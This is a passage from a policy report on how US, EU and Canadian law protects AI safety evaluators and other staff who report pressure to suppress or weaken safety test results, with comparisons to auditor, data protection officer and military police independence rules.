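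The special protection in SB 53 would be at greater risk. A developer could argue that it regulates model development because it covers people who manage the risks of frontier models. Employees would answer that it regulates dismissals. If the developer won, covered employees in California could lose their clearest right to report dangers that don't involve a violation of law. Section 113 would restore that right only if its cross-reference works.

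The FRONTIER Act as introduced would override less. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A ban on retaliation falls outside those areas. But Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones. That could remove the state duties that employees may now report developers for breaching, even if the ban on retaliation stayed in place.

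Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote on a combined bill in December. After the election, Trahan began rewriting the bill, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him. Her outline of 19 November would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. A week later, she had not published a new text.

The Trump administration has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules override some of them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. SB 53 remains in force unless Congress or a court displaces it.

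### Reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can already act against some agreements that silence staff. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule binds private companies as well as listed ones. In 2015 the SEC fined KBR, an engineering company, $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal inquiries that they could face discipline if they discussed the matter without the company's lawyers' permission. The SEC did not know of anyone the warning had silenced.

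In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. Whistleblowers made a similar allegation about OpenAI's agreements in July 2024, and Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about them that year. The SEC does not appear to have penalized OpenAI over the agreements.

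Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the Securities and Exchange Commission about possible violations of securities law. To use it, the evaluator in the rerun test would have to connect the missing score with investors. This is possible even at a private company, because securities fraud law covers private sales of shares. If the developer told investors that its model had passed its safety tests, and the 31 per cent result would have delayed an important product, the statement might be fraudulent.

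The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets employees sue for double back pay if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a suspected securities violation. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that this protection covers only people who reported to the SEC before the retaliation, so an evaluator who told only her manager would have no claim under the Act.

### What a stock market listing changes

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, protects internal reports. It applies to companies that have registered a class of securities with the SEC or must file regular reports with it, and to subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts. It covers reports of suspected mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, and of suspected breaches of SEC rules or federal law on fraud against shareholders. An employee has 180 days to complain of retaliation to the Secretary of Labor,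 twice as long as S. 1792 would allow, though she would recover her lost pay only once.

Anthropic reportedly listed its shares in November 2026. If it completed the listing, section 806 now covers its staff. The company could not lawfully punish an evaluator for telling her supervisor that it had misled shareholders about a model's tests. The audit committee of a listed company's board must also accept confidential, anonymous complaints from employees about accounting and auditing. Neither rule gives her a right to complain about a test itself. If an altered score would not matter to investors, or the company said nothing about it to them, she would have to rely on California law.

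Section 806 might also protect the contractor in the rerun test. The Supreme Court held in 2014 that the section can protect employees of a private firm that works for a public company, so it might bar his own employer from punishing him for reporting fraud on the developer's shareholders. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, has long been subject to the section, but many of DeepMind's researchers work in London, and American appeals courts have refused to apply it to employees based abroad.

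A case against the Swiss bank UBS shows that section 806 can cover complaints about pressure to change a finding. Trevor Murray, a research strategist, had to certify under SEC rules that his published reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that leaders of a trading desk were pressing him to make the reports more favourable to their business, and UBS dismissed him soon afterwards. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that he did not have to prove the bank meant to retaliate, only that his complaint contributed to the dismissal. But in 2025 an appeals court overturned the jury's verdict in his favour because the jury had been given incorrect instructions.

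Murray could bring his case because an SEC rule protected the independence of his reports. No equivalent federal rule requires an AI evaluator to certify that a risk rating is her own, so she cannot cite pressure to change the rating as a violation in itself.

### The rule against improperly influencing auditors

The SEC gives outside accountants stronger protection for their work. Under Rule 13b2-2, a company's officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, may not "coerce, manipulate, mislead, or fraudulently influence" the independent accountant who audits its financial statements. They break the rule if they knew or should have known that their action, if successful, could make those statements materially misleading. The SEC need not show that the accountant gave in or that anyone lost a job.

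Suppose a finance director threatens to replace the auditor unless she accepts sales that the company has not yet made. The threat breaks the rule even if she refuses. The rule still allows him to argue with her about accounting and to correct her if she misread a contract. Whether he has applied improper pressure depends on the means he used and the likely effect on the accounts. The same test would be useful for safety work, where the manager's motive is often hard to prove.

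A similar rule for safety evaluations would cover the vice-president's order in the rerun test, but Rule 13b2-2 does not. It protects independent accountants, not employees such as the evaluator or even the company's own accountants. It also covers financial statements filed with the SEC, and a risk report is not one. Outside evaluators such as METR are independent of the developer, but they do not audit its accounts. The rule could apply if an executive hid a dangerous test result from the independent accountant and the result affected the accounts, for example because the company expected large claims for damages. Even then, it would protect only the accuracy of the accounts.

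Only the SEC can bring a civil case under the rule, so an auditor who is pressured has no right to a hearing of her own. She does have leverage that an employee lacks, because a listed company must announce its audit firm's resignation but not an evaluator's. The company must make the announcement within four business days and disclose certain disagreements over accounting or auditing. The firm must then state whether it agrees with the company's account.

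The House draft of June 2026 would have brought part of this system to AI. It would have required large developers to hire licensed outside organisations to audit their safety work, and to give those auditors access to records and staff. It would have punished developers for refusing access and barred auditors from knowingly making misstatements. But it had no counterpart to Rule 13b2-2, so an executive would not have broken the law merely by pressuring an auditor, or the company's own evaluators, to produce a better result.

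## European Union whistleblower law and the AI Act

In the European Union, all four people in the rerun test could in principle report it to a regulator with legal protection, though some national laws may not yet provide for this. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn of through their work. The regulator is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

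### How the Directive reaches the AI Act

The Directive applies to listed areas of EU law, including product safety, consumer protection, privacy and network security. The list did not mention the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. But under Article 87 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation".

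Article 87 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that before then, people who reported breaches of the Act had to rely mainly on confidentiality. *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), by the nonprofit AIWI, argued that the Directive already covered the Act because the Act is a product safety law. That argument could still help an employee whose country has not updated its whistleblower law.

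A directive works through national laws, so an evaluator in Dublin would sue under Ireland's. Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to the Directive for AI staff, found that every member state had adopted a whistleblower law by July 2025. But the Commission had reported a year earlier that several of these laws covered too few breaches or protected people too weakly. Member states had also not yet added the AI Act to their laws, and Ireland had not designated a specialised authority to receive reports about AI. This may have changed since. If a national law lists the EU rules it covers and omits the AI Act, an employer could argue that the evaluator isn't protected, and she would have to persuade a court that Article 87 protects her despite the omission.

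Koivula and Koch also think it unclear whether reports about risks from models that a company uses only internally qualify for protection. The AI Act exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). After an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, which began during a test inside OpenAI, a developer could argue that the Act's duties did not apply because it had not yet put the model on the market. An employee could answer that the company was testing the model in order to sell it.

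### Who can report, and what

The Directive protects employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, trainees, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. It also covers former workers, and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. California gives its special protection only to employees responsible for managing critical safety risks.

The Directive extends some of this protection to people who have not made a report themselves. A colleague who confidentially helps someone make a report is a "facilitator", and the company may not punish him for it. It also may not retaliate against the whistleblower's relatives or colleagues through their work, or against a firm that employs her.

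A report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the covered areas. The whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it falls within the Directive. She may also report a breach that is very likely to happen, or an attempt to conceal one. Under the Directive, a breach also includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without violating its wording. This could help an evaluator whose manager withdraws computing time from a test because its early results look bad. She could argue that the law requires testing so that developers discover dangers, and that the manager stopped the test to avoid discovering one.

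However, the Directive has no general provision for dangers that break no law, unlike the Senate's AI Whistleblower Protection Act. But the AI Office welcomes information about any activity that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust, according to AIWI. An employee who reports such an activity may lack protection against retaliation if she has no reason to suspect a breach.

The Directive helps somewhat with the duty-speech problem, because it does not exclude safety staff whose job is to find faults. But it protects internal reports made through the channels it describes. An evaluator who enters the 31 per cent score in her usual test summary may not have made such a report, and would be safer if she also sent the score to the company's whistleblowing office.

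### Where to report, and when to go public

A whistleblower may report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. Governments must encourage, but cannot require, internal reporting where the company can deal with the problem effectively and the whistleblower sees no risk of retaliation.

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must appoint an impartial person or department to follow up on reports. They must also acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. The channel must be open to the company's own workers, but member states need not require companies to open it to contractors. An American developer whose European subsidiary has 30 staff may not need a channel there.

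Public authorities must acknowledge reports within seven days. They have three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases, and must tell the whistleblower the final outcome of any investigation. People who report to an EU body such as the AI Office qualify for protection on the same terms.

The Directive sometimes protects people who go to the press, which neither California's SB 53 nor the federal bills expressly do. The evaluator may make her information public if she has reported to an authority, not just internally, and it takes no appropriate action in time. She may go public immediately if she reasonably believes the breach is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it could cause irreversible damage. She may also do so if reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or probably achieve little, perhaps because the company would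 destroy the evidence. A developer that has already hidden one test result might well hide others, but a court would probably want more specific grounds for her fear.

These rules would not clearly have protected Tomek Korbak's private conversations with METR, which were neither reports to a public authority nor public disclosures.

### Proving retaliation

Suppose again that the developer dismisses the evaluator for sending test data to her personal email account, soon after she reported the missing score. Under the Directive, she has to prove only that she made a protected report and then suffered harm. Unlike in California, she need not show that the report contributed to her dismissal. The court presumes that the dismissal was retaliation, and the company must prove that it had "duly justified grounds" for it. The Directive leaves the strength of proof required from the company to national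 law.

She might not be liable for copying the data, because she is liable for obtaining the information she reported only if doing so was a separate crime. She also does not violate a confidentiality agreement or unlawfully disclose a trade secret if she reasonably believed that she had to reveal the information to expose the breach. No contract can waive these rights, even through an arbitration clause agreed before the dispute.

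National law must give whistleblowers full compensation, and temporary remedies while their case continues. It must also penalise companies that retaliate or hinder reporting, and people who knowingly report falsehoods. The accused vice-president is presumed innocent and has the right to answer the accusation and see his file. The authorities must keep his identity confidential while they investigate.

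### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models may use it, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Pingen lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management among those eligible. Users can write in any official EU language and attach documents. The tool gives each user a secure inbox through which the Office can ask questions without learning who they are.

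Three staff members receive all reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI, which gave the Office limited advice on the tool's policies, describes these safeguards as promising but says it cannot check how they work in practice. The Office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it can handle the case. It should then report back within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

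An evaluator must choose the right form, because the Office also runs a public complaints tool. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), that tool requires complainants to identify themselves and does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model developers. Businesses that build products on someone else's model have a separate route for those complaints.

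Once it has a lead, the Office can demand documents from a developer, and it can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient. It can ask the Commission to impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. In the rerun case, the Office could request the results and settings of every run, and a developer that again left out the 31 per cent figure could face a fine for giving misleading information.

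The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluations, and the Commission did not name the developers that received them. Other requests, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies.

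It is less certain that the Office can examine many insider reports. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have published how many whistleblower reports it has received, or whether any led to an investigation. National courts, not the Office, decide whether a dismissed evaluator gets her job back.

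### Staff outside the Union

Many people who test frontier models work in San Francisco or London. They may use the AI Office's tool, but the Directive generally does not protect them. Its protection does not depend on citizenship. Koivula and Koch think the Directive covers both people who work abroad under an EU employment contract and people who work in the Union under a foreign one.

The AI Office's tool offers an evaluator in California anonymity and a regulator with technical staff. But state law may not protect her report, because SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among the recipients of protected disclosures, and section 1102.5 of the Labor Code covers only breaches of local, state and federal law. If the same facts also violated SB 53, she could argue that the AI Office is a "government agency" under section 1102.5, but she would be safer if she also reported to California's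 Attorney General.

As with OpenAI's hotline, anonymity would do little to protect the team lead, because the vice-president would know who had reported his order as soon as the AI Office asked about it.

### What developers have promised in the code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them by state-of-the-art methods and to reduce their systemic risks (large-scale risks to the public). The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter. Meta has refused to sign and must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Kodama and Chen note that the AI Office may send more requests for information to companies that have not signed.

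The chapter separates responsibilities that one executive might otherwise hold. Under its preferred arrangement, a board committee oversees risk management, while the executives in charge of research and products manage the risks their work creates. Another executive, who must not be responsible for research or product development, supports and monitors how those risks are managed. An internal auditor or similar person checks whether the system is adequate and reports to the board or another independent body. Companies may choose a different structure if it suits them, but those that follow this arrangement are presumed to meet the requirement.

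Mia Glaese is responsible for both research and safety at OpenAI, so her position does not fit the monitoring role. OpenAI may have given that role to someone else, or it could defend a different arrangement. The code still gives the AI Office a reason to ask which executive monitors risk without also being responsible for research.

Signatories must also give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. In 2024 Jan Leike complained that his team at OpenAI lacked computing power. If the team's work concerned systemic risks, the question under the code would now be whether it had enough computing power for those risks, not whether it had received the 20 per cent that OpenAI promised.

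Under a further measure on company culture, staff should be able to challenge decisions about risk, and those who assess risk should be independent enough to do so without bias. The company should tell workers about its whistleblowing policy every year, and should not retaliate against anyone who gives competent authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. The promise not to retaliate is broader than the Directive in that it does not require a suspected breach of law and is not limited to staff with EU contracts. But the chapter lists these points as indicators of a healthy risk culture, and an employee in California could not easily sue over a promise her employer made in a code for regulators.

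The AI Office's power to act against interference probably depends on whether the interference succeeded. The Office enforces the AI Act and uses the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to judge whether a signatory complies. The code requires tests that bring out a model's full abilities and reflect what realistic attackers could achieve. A test that allows one attempt and no tools falls short, and it makes the developer's safety report misleading. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that developers must send this report to the Office before they put a model on the market.

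If the evaluator refused the vice-president's order and published the higher score, the test would remain sound. The company might have broken its promise to protect her independence, but the Office would have a much weaker case under the Act. The American rule on pressuring auditors is stricter, since an executive can break it even if the auditor resists.

### Data protection officers

EU law already forbids employers to tell their data protection officers what to conclude. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires many organisations to appoint such an officer, who advises them on privacy law, monitors their compliance and deals with the national privacy regulator. An AI developer that analyses millions of users' conversations would normally need one.

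Article 38(3) of the GDPR protects the independence of an organisation's data protection officer. The organisation must ensure that the officer receives no instructions on how to carry out their tasks, and it may not dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

Europe's privacy regulators explained the ban on instructions in guidelines they revised in 2017. An employer may not tell the officer what result to reach, how to investigate a complaint or whether to consult the regulator. Suppose an officer finds that a new chatbot feature stores medical details unlawfully. The head of product may argue with her, and the company's leaders may launch the feature anyway and risk a fine, but none of them may order her to change her finding.

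In *Leistritz* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR itself forbids only dismissals connected with a data protection officer's tasks, but that countries may give officers more protection. A German company had dismissed its data protection officer, who was also its head of legal affairs, because it was outsourcing the work. German law allowed such a dismissal only for just cause, even if the reason had nothing to do with privacy. The court added that this extra protection must not stop a company from removing an officer who lacks the necessary skills or fails to do the job.

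*X-FAB Dresden* (2023) concerned a data protection officer who also chaired his company's works council, a body that represents employees. The court ruled that an officer has a conflict of interest if another role requires them to decide why and how the company processes personal data. National courts must decide case by case whether such a conflict exists. A similar rule for AI safety would cast doubt on Anthropic's arrangement, in which the Responsible Scaling Officer helps decide whether a model can go ahead and also receives complaints about that process.

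The GDPR bans instructions to data protection officers about how to do their work, so a manager's order to change a finding breaches EU law. The officer can report the order under the Whistleblower Directive, which covers privacy law, without showing that the finding was correct or why the manager wanted it changed. The privacy regulator can fine the company up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Such a report comes close to an interference complaint, although the GDPR gives the officer no special procedure for making one.

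The AI Act contains no equivalent rule for safety evaluators. Extending Article 38(3) to all of them would create difficulties because it protects an adviser with defined tasks, whereas a testing team needs someone to assign its work and correct its mistakes. A lawmaker could instead protect the person who signs the final risk assessment and forbid anyone outside the safety team from dictating its result.

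### The rerun test under European law

Suppose all four people work in Dublin, the model falls under the AI Act's strictest rules, and Irish law fully applies the Directive to the Act. The evaluator could report that the company tested the model inadequately and gave the AI Office a misleading result. She would not need to know who gave the order. It also would not matter that human hackers might direct the attacks, because the code, unlike SB 53, covers offensive cyber abilities in general. She could have a case even if both scores were below the company's threshold, because the duty to test properly does not depend on the score.

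Her lead could report the order itself and would have the same protection against retaliation. Like SB 53, the Directive would not excuse her part in weakening the test.

The engineer would not have to show that he belonged to the safety staff, but he would need more evidence than the fact that a job was repeated. However, the Directive could protect him as a facilitator if he retrieved the log of the first run to help the evaluator with her report.

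The contractor benefits most. He could report to the AI Office even if the developer's internal channel excluded him, and neither his own employer nor the developer could lawfully punish him. The developer would also be retaliating if it cancelled its contract with his firm because of his report, and the firm could seek compensation.

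## Police complaint systems in Canada and in England and Wales

Canada's military police have a formal procedure for complaining that someone interfered with their work, which Europe's data protection officers lack. Parliament created it in 1998 for these officers, who investigate soldiers while serving as soldiers themselves. The Military Police Complaints Commission, a civilian body outside the armed forces, investigates the complaints and reports its findings. England and Wales have no equivalent procedure. Police officers there rely on whistleblower law, and a small group of outside organisations can complain about patterns of bad policing.

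### Why Canada created the interference complaint

In the early 1990s, Canadian military police served under the commanders of the troops they investigated. Only a soldier's own chain of command could charge him under military law. The arrangement became a national scandal after Canadian paratroopers killed Somali civilians during a 1993 mission. An investigation report that August criticized an unexplained five-week delay, during which physical evidence disappeared, memories faded and soldiers had time to agree on a story. According to the Military Police Complaints Commission, at least one investigator believed that senior commanders had actively interfered.

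A public inquiry concluded in 1997 that a commander could affect how far an investigation went and what resources it had, even without meaning to. Military police also had personal reasons to be careful. The Military Police Complaints Commission's *Interference with Military Police Investigations* (2002) explains that their promotion depended partly on the commander's assessment, and that a thorough investigation could discredit him or the whole unit.

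The reforms that followed removed some of this work from commanders' control. The armed forces set up a National Investigation Service for serious and sensitive offences, with its own power to lay charges. Its investigators answered to the Provost Marshal, the head of the military police, not to local commanders. In 1998 the Provost Marshal's superior, the Vice Chief of the Defence Staff, agreed in writing not to direct particular investigations. Most other military police stayed under local commanders until 2011, when the Provost Marshal took command of all military police for their policing work.

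Military police thus gained something close to an independent reporting line. But they were still soldiers, with ranks, postings and superiors outside the police, and a senior officer could still pressure them. Parliament therefore gave them their own type of complaint, separate from the public's complaints against police. In 2014 the Commission knew of no other police oversight body with an explicit mandate to hear such complaints.

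The procedure protects police independence, which Canadian courts recognise separately. In *R. v. Campbell* (1999), the Supreme Court held that police officers investigating a crime answer to the law and take no direction from the government.

### What section 250.19 covers

Section 250.19 of the National Defence Act, set out in the Government of Canada's *Complaints by military police*, allows any member of the military police who conducts or supervises an investigation, or has done so, to complain if they believe on reasonable grounds that someone "improperly interfered" with it. The complaint may be about an officer of any rank, a non-commissioned member or a senior official of the defence department, but the section does not mention the defence minister.

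Suppose a corporal in the military police is investigating missing fuel, and a major in the transport unit warns her that she will regret interviewing his drivers. The corporal, her police supervisor and the investigator who had the case before her can all complain to the Commission. A military police colleague who only overheard the threat cannot, and neither can a driver whom the major told to keep quiet. Either of them could give evidence if the corporal complained, but they could not make the Commission investigate. The Commission's chairperson can order a public interest investigation only into a complaint that someone has already made.

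Under the Act, improper interference includes intimidation and abuse of authority, but Parliament did not define it further, so the Commission has had to work out the rest case by case. In 2002 its examples included encouraging soldiers not to cooperate, threatening witnesses and leaking information, whether true or false. It added that a superior can interfere by doing nothing, and cited a director of Quebec's provincial police who had assigned three investigators to examine alleged crimes by his own officers. The investigators asked him to step in when colleagues intimidated them, and he refused.

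A complainant does not have to show that anyone meant to harm the investigation. This is the main difference from the crime of obstructing a police officer, which requires a wilful act and proof beyond reasonable doubt. But the person accused must have known about the investigation, or at least had reason to ask whether there was one. In a 2002 case, the Commission found no interference when a police detachment commander emailed all his staff to find out who had written an anonymous letter. He did not know that another investigator had opened a case against the writer, because that investigator had not told him.

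The Commission reached the opposite conclusion about a base commander in 2006. A young soldier had died suddenly, and police had sealed his room while they investigated possible drug use. His parents had come to the base and wanted to take his belongings home. Out of sympathy, the commander sent a junior officer to collect them, and the officer cut the police tape and removed the padlock. The Commission found that the commander had interfered, even though he had nothing to hide, because he knew of at least one investigation and should have consulted the police before overriding them.

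The Commission has exclusive authority over interference complaints, so the Provost Marshal cannot take one over or settle it first. The chairperson may refuse to investigate if the complaint is frivolous, vexatious or made in bad faith, if another procedure suits it better, or if an investigation is unnecessary or impracticable. Otherwise, according to the Military Police Complaints Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), the case goes through these steps:

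1. The Commission investigates and writes an interim report with findings and recommendations.
2. The report goes to the minister, the Provost Marshal and the military's chief legal officer. It also goes to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the most senior officer, or to the deputy minister if the accused is a civilian official.
3. The Chief of the Defence Staff or the deputy minister issues a notice of action, which must give reasons for rejecting any recommendation.
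4. The Commission considers the notice and sends a final report to the complainant and the accused, among others.

The Commission cannot discipline or fine anyone, or order the police to reopen a case. It can compel witnesses and documents only if the chairperson calls a public hearing. An investigator who wins her complaint therefore gets a finding that the major interfered and a reply from his superiors, but the fuel inquiry may stay as he left it.

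### Conduct complaints

Anyone may complain about how military police carry out their policing duties, even without a connection to an investigation. For example, a union representative with no such connection complained in November 2024 on behalf of a civilian painter at a Montreal base. The painter alleged that military police had pointed weapons at him, dragged him and torn his clothes during an exercise that simulated a shooting.

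Such conduct complaints go first to the Provost Marshal's own office. A complainant who dislikes the result can ask the Commission to review it. In the painter's case, the deputy Provost Marshal replied that training did not count as policing, and gave no reasons. The Provost Marshal later cited the same ground for refusing to give the Commission any documents. In July 2025 the chairperson called a public hearing, which would let her summon witnesses and records.

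A colleague outside an investigation can therefore complain about the police but not about the major who threatened them. If the military policeman at the next desk wanted to bring the fuel inquiry to an outside body, he could formally do so only by filing a conduct complaint that the corporal had failed to interview the drivers. That complaint would accuse the corporal rather than the major who applied the pressure. The Commission warned in 2002 that investigators who give in to a superior expose themselves to complaints of this kind, with serious consequences for their careers.

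### How many complaints succeed

Military police rarely file interference complaints. The Commission received only four in its first three years and 26 by August 2014, or fewer than two a year. In 2025 it received two new interference complaints and 72 new conduct complaints. Conduct complaints have varied more, with 51 in 2021, 49 in 2022, 84 in 2023 and 63 in 2024.

By August 2014 the Commission had decided 14 of the 26 cases on their merits and upheld three. Seven were still pending, and the rest had been withdrawn, settled informally or found to be outside the Commission's jurisdiction. Results differed sharply depending on whom the complainant accused.

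| Person accused | Complaints received | Decided on the merits | Upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| The complainant's military police supervisor | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| Anyone else | 13 | 5 | 3 |

One of the three upheld complaints concerned the dead soldier's belongings. In another, an officer from outside the police ordered military police into his office during a traffic stop to explain themselves, and accused one of them of insubordination when their answers did not satisfy him. The Commission held that such an officer must accept a military police member's decision to decline an order because of police work.

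The remaining case began when border officials found marijuana on three soldiers who were about to go abroad. Their unit's adjutant, an administrative officer, wanted to know quickly which of them owned it so that the others could leave. He contacted an outside law enforcement agency and declared two of them innocent while the National Investigation Service was still investigating. The Commission accepted that urgent operations might sometimes justify a parallel inquiry, but found that the adjutant had interfered with the investigation.

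The small number of complaints is hard to interpret. In 2002 the chairperson attributed it to ignorance of the procedure and fear of bad assessments, lost postings and missed promotions. She asked for a ban on reprisals, and one took effect eleven and a half years later. By 2014 the Commission believed military police knew enough about the procedure, which leaves fear, satisfaction and a low rate of interference as possible explanations. It acknowledged that it had no data on unreported cases.

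### Where supervision ends

The Commission treats supervisors more leniently because of how Canadian law divides responsibility for a police decision. Police officers must form their own belief that they have legal grounds for an arrest, a search or a charge, and no superior may order them to believe it. Once the grounds exist, a superior may still end the investigation or decide that nobody will lay the charge.

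A 1981 Federal Court case shows how much discretion a superior has over an investigation. Sergeant Wool of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police suspected a former Yukon justice minister of shielding a property developer from prosecution. Senior officials and a special prosecutor reviewed the evidence and thought it too weak. Wool persisted, and his commander removed him from the case and recommended posting him elsewhere. The court refused to stop the commander, because a commander may decide how much of his resources one investigation deserves and may judge that an investigator has lost his objectivity.

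Four of the Commission's decisions show how it applies these ideas to the military police. In the Military Police Complaints Commission's *Interference Case MPCC‑2005‑035 Summary*, the accused was a commander at another base, not a police supervisor. He insisted that an investigator arrange interviews with members of his unit through the chain of command, but the investigator insisted on contacting them directly to protect the integrity of his inquiry. Both positions were reasonable, since a commander needs to know when police are investigating his people, but a warning passed down the chain could reach the suspect. The summary gives no finding for either man. The Commission recommended a general policy on such contacts, and the Chief of the Defence Staff told the Provost Marshal to review the existing one.

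In the most troubling case, described in the Military Police Complaints Commission's *Interference Case MPCC‑2014‑022 Summary*, an intelligence coordinator was investigating a possible criminal organisation that included current and former soldiers. A police sergeant in his local chain of command deleted information from the electronic file and told him to "stand down". The coordinator also answered to a separate intelligence chain of command, and the sergeant had no authority to alter an intelligence file. The Commission still found no interference. The sergeant had reasonably mistaken the file for an ordinary one, which he would have had the right to change, and the deleted information survived in a related file. He gave the order because an intelligence officer in a civilian force had raised important concerns about the coordinator's work.

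The surviving copy mattered because it suggested that the sergeant was not trying to suppress anything. If he had erased the only record, as the vice-president in the rerun test tried to do with the 31 per cent figure, it would have been harder to believe that he had made an honest mistake about his authority.

The Military Police Complaints Commission's *Interference Case MPCC‑2021‑058 Summary* describes a complaint by a recruit with six months' experience. A man had driven off in a friend's unlocked car as a prank, and the recruit, unaware that it was a prank, pursued him with lights and sirens. The recruit's shift supervisor later told him to record that the police would recommend charges. The recruit reversed the entry, and the supervisor made him change it back. The recruit believed he was being ordered to lay criminal charges, but the supervisor meant that the police would recommend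 charges under military law to the man's unit, as police orders required.

The supervisor also made the recruit reissue a notice to the car's owner in order to add a second offence. The Commission called this overzealous but found no interference, because both men agreed that there were legal grounds for the charge and nothing suggested that the supervisor was vindictive.

In the fourth case, the complainant was himself a supervisor. He and a subordinate investigated six soldiers on an overseas mission for breaking the rules on alcohol and cannabis and making too much noise. His superior, a military police captain, repeatedly raised the question of which charges he would lay. According to the Military Police Complaints Commission's *Interference Case MPCC‑2022‑055 Summary*, she was making sure that the investigators had weighed everything police orders told them to consider, including justice,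 accountability and the interests of the armed forces. Persistence alone did not make her questions improper. The Commission observed that police supervisors hold a "privileged position", because the same conduct from someone outside the police might be interference.

The Commission therefore does not excuse an officer outside the police for directing an investigation, even if his intentions were good, because he has no authority to do so. A police supervisor does have that authority, so the outcome in her case depends on whether she acted in good faith and for a proper purpose.

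The Commission may still need to investigate a complaint against a supervisor before rejecting it. In a 2009 case, the wife of a senior soldier caused a minor collision on a base. The head of police there moved the file to a more junior investigator, and the original investigator believed the head of police had also ruled out charges. The Commission accepted that he wanted to give the junior officer practice while her colleague was away on a course, but it could not exclude favouritism without investigating.

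There are two plausible explanations for why nine supervisors were accused and none was found at fault. Most of these complaints may have arisen from misunderstandings, as the recruit's did. The Commission leaned towards this view in 2014, when it suggested teaching investigators what their supervisors are allowed to do. But some supervisors may have acted in bad faith without being found at fault, because bad faith leaves little evidence and an investigator who cannot compel documents will struggle to find it. It is impossible to tell from the figures how much each explanation contributes.

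### What happens after a finding

The prank case exposed a gap in the procedure. The Commission made four recommendations in its report, on training, emergency driving, vehicle cameras and recordings of dispatch calls. The law required a reply from the Chief of the Defence Staff, but in practice only the Provost Marshal could carry them out. In 2023 the Provost Marshal told the Commission that he had no legal responsibility to respond to reports on interference, though he would review the recommendations and take "appropriate action as necessary". The chairperson asked the minister to help her get a proper answer.

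In a June 2025 report, the Commission wrote that the Provost Marshal's office had gone from resisting civilian oversight to refusing to respect it. According to a Canadian Press story carried by CKOM, the Commission accused the office of closing complaints on "dubious" readings of the law, failing to tell complainants of their right to a review, and routinely refusing to respond in interference cases.

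Brigadier-General Vanessa Hanrahan, who had become Provost Marshal the previous December, acknowledged the criticism and said she was fully committed to the Commission's mandate. She said the two bodies sometimes read the law differently, especially on disclosing information, and that her office considered every recommendation carefully. She denied using criminal investigations to avoid dealing with complaints. The Commission called that inaccurate and pointed to a complaint that her office had closed, rather than paused, when it opened a criminal investigation.

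Some of this improved during 2025. The Military Police Complaints Commission saw no further closures of that kind, and the number of conduct files more than a year old in the Provost Marshal's office fell from 76 to 51. But the Provost Marshal still declined to answer some recommendations, again because no law obliged her to. Of the 59 recommendations she received with final reports that year, she accepted 18 in full and 22 in part, and rejected 19. Those figures do not separate interference complaints from conduct complaints.

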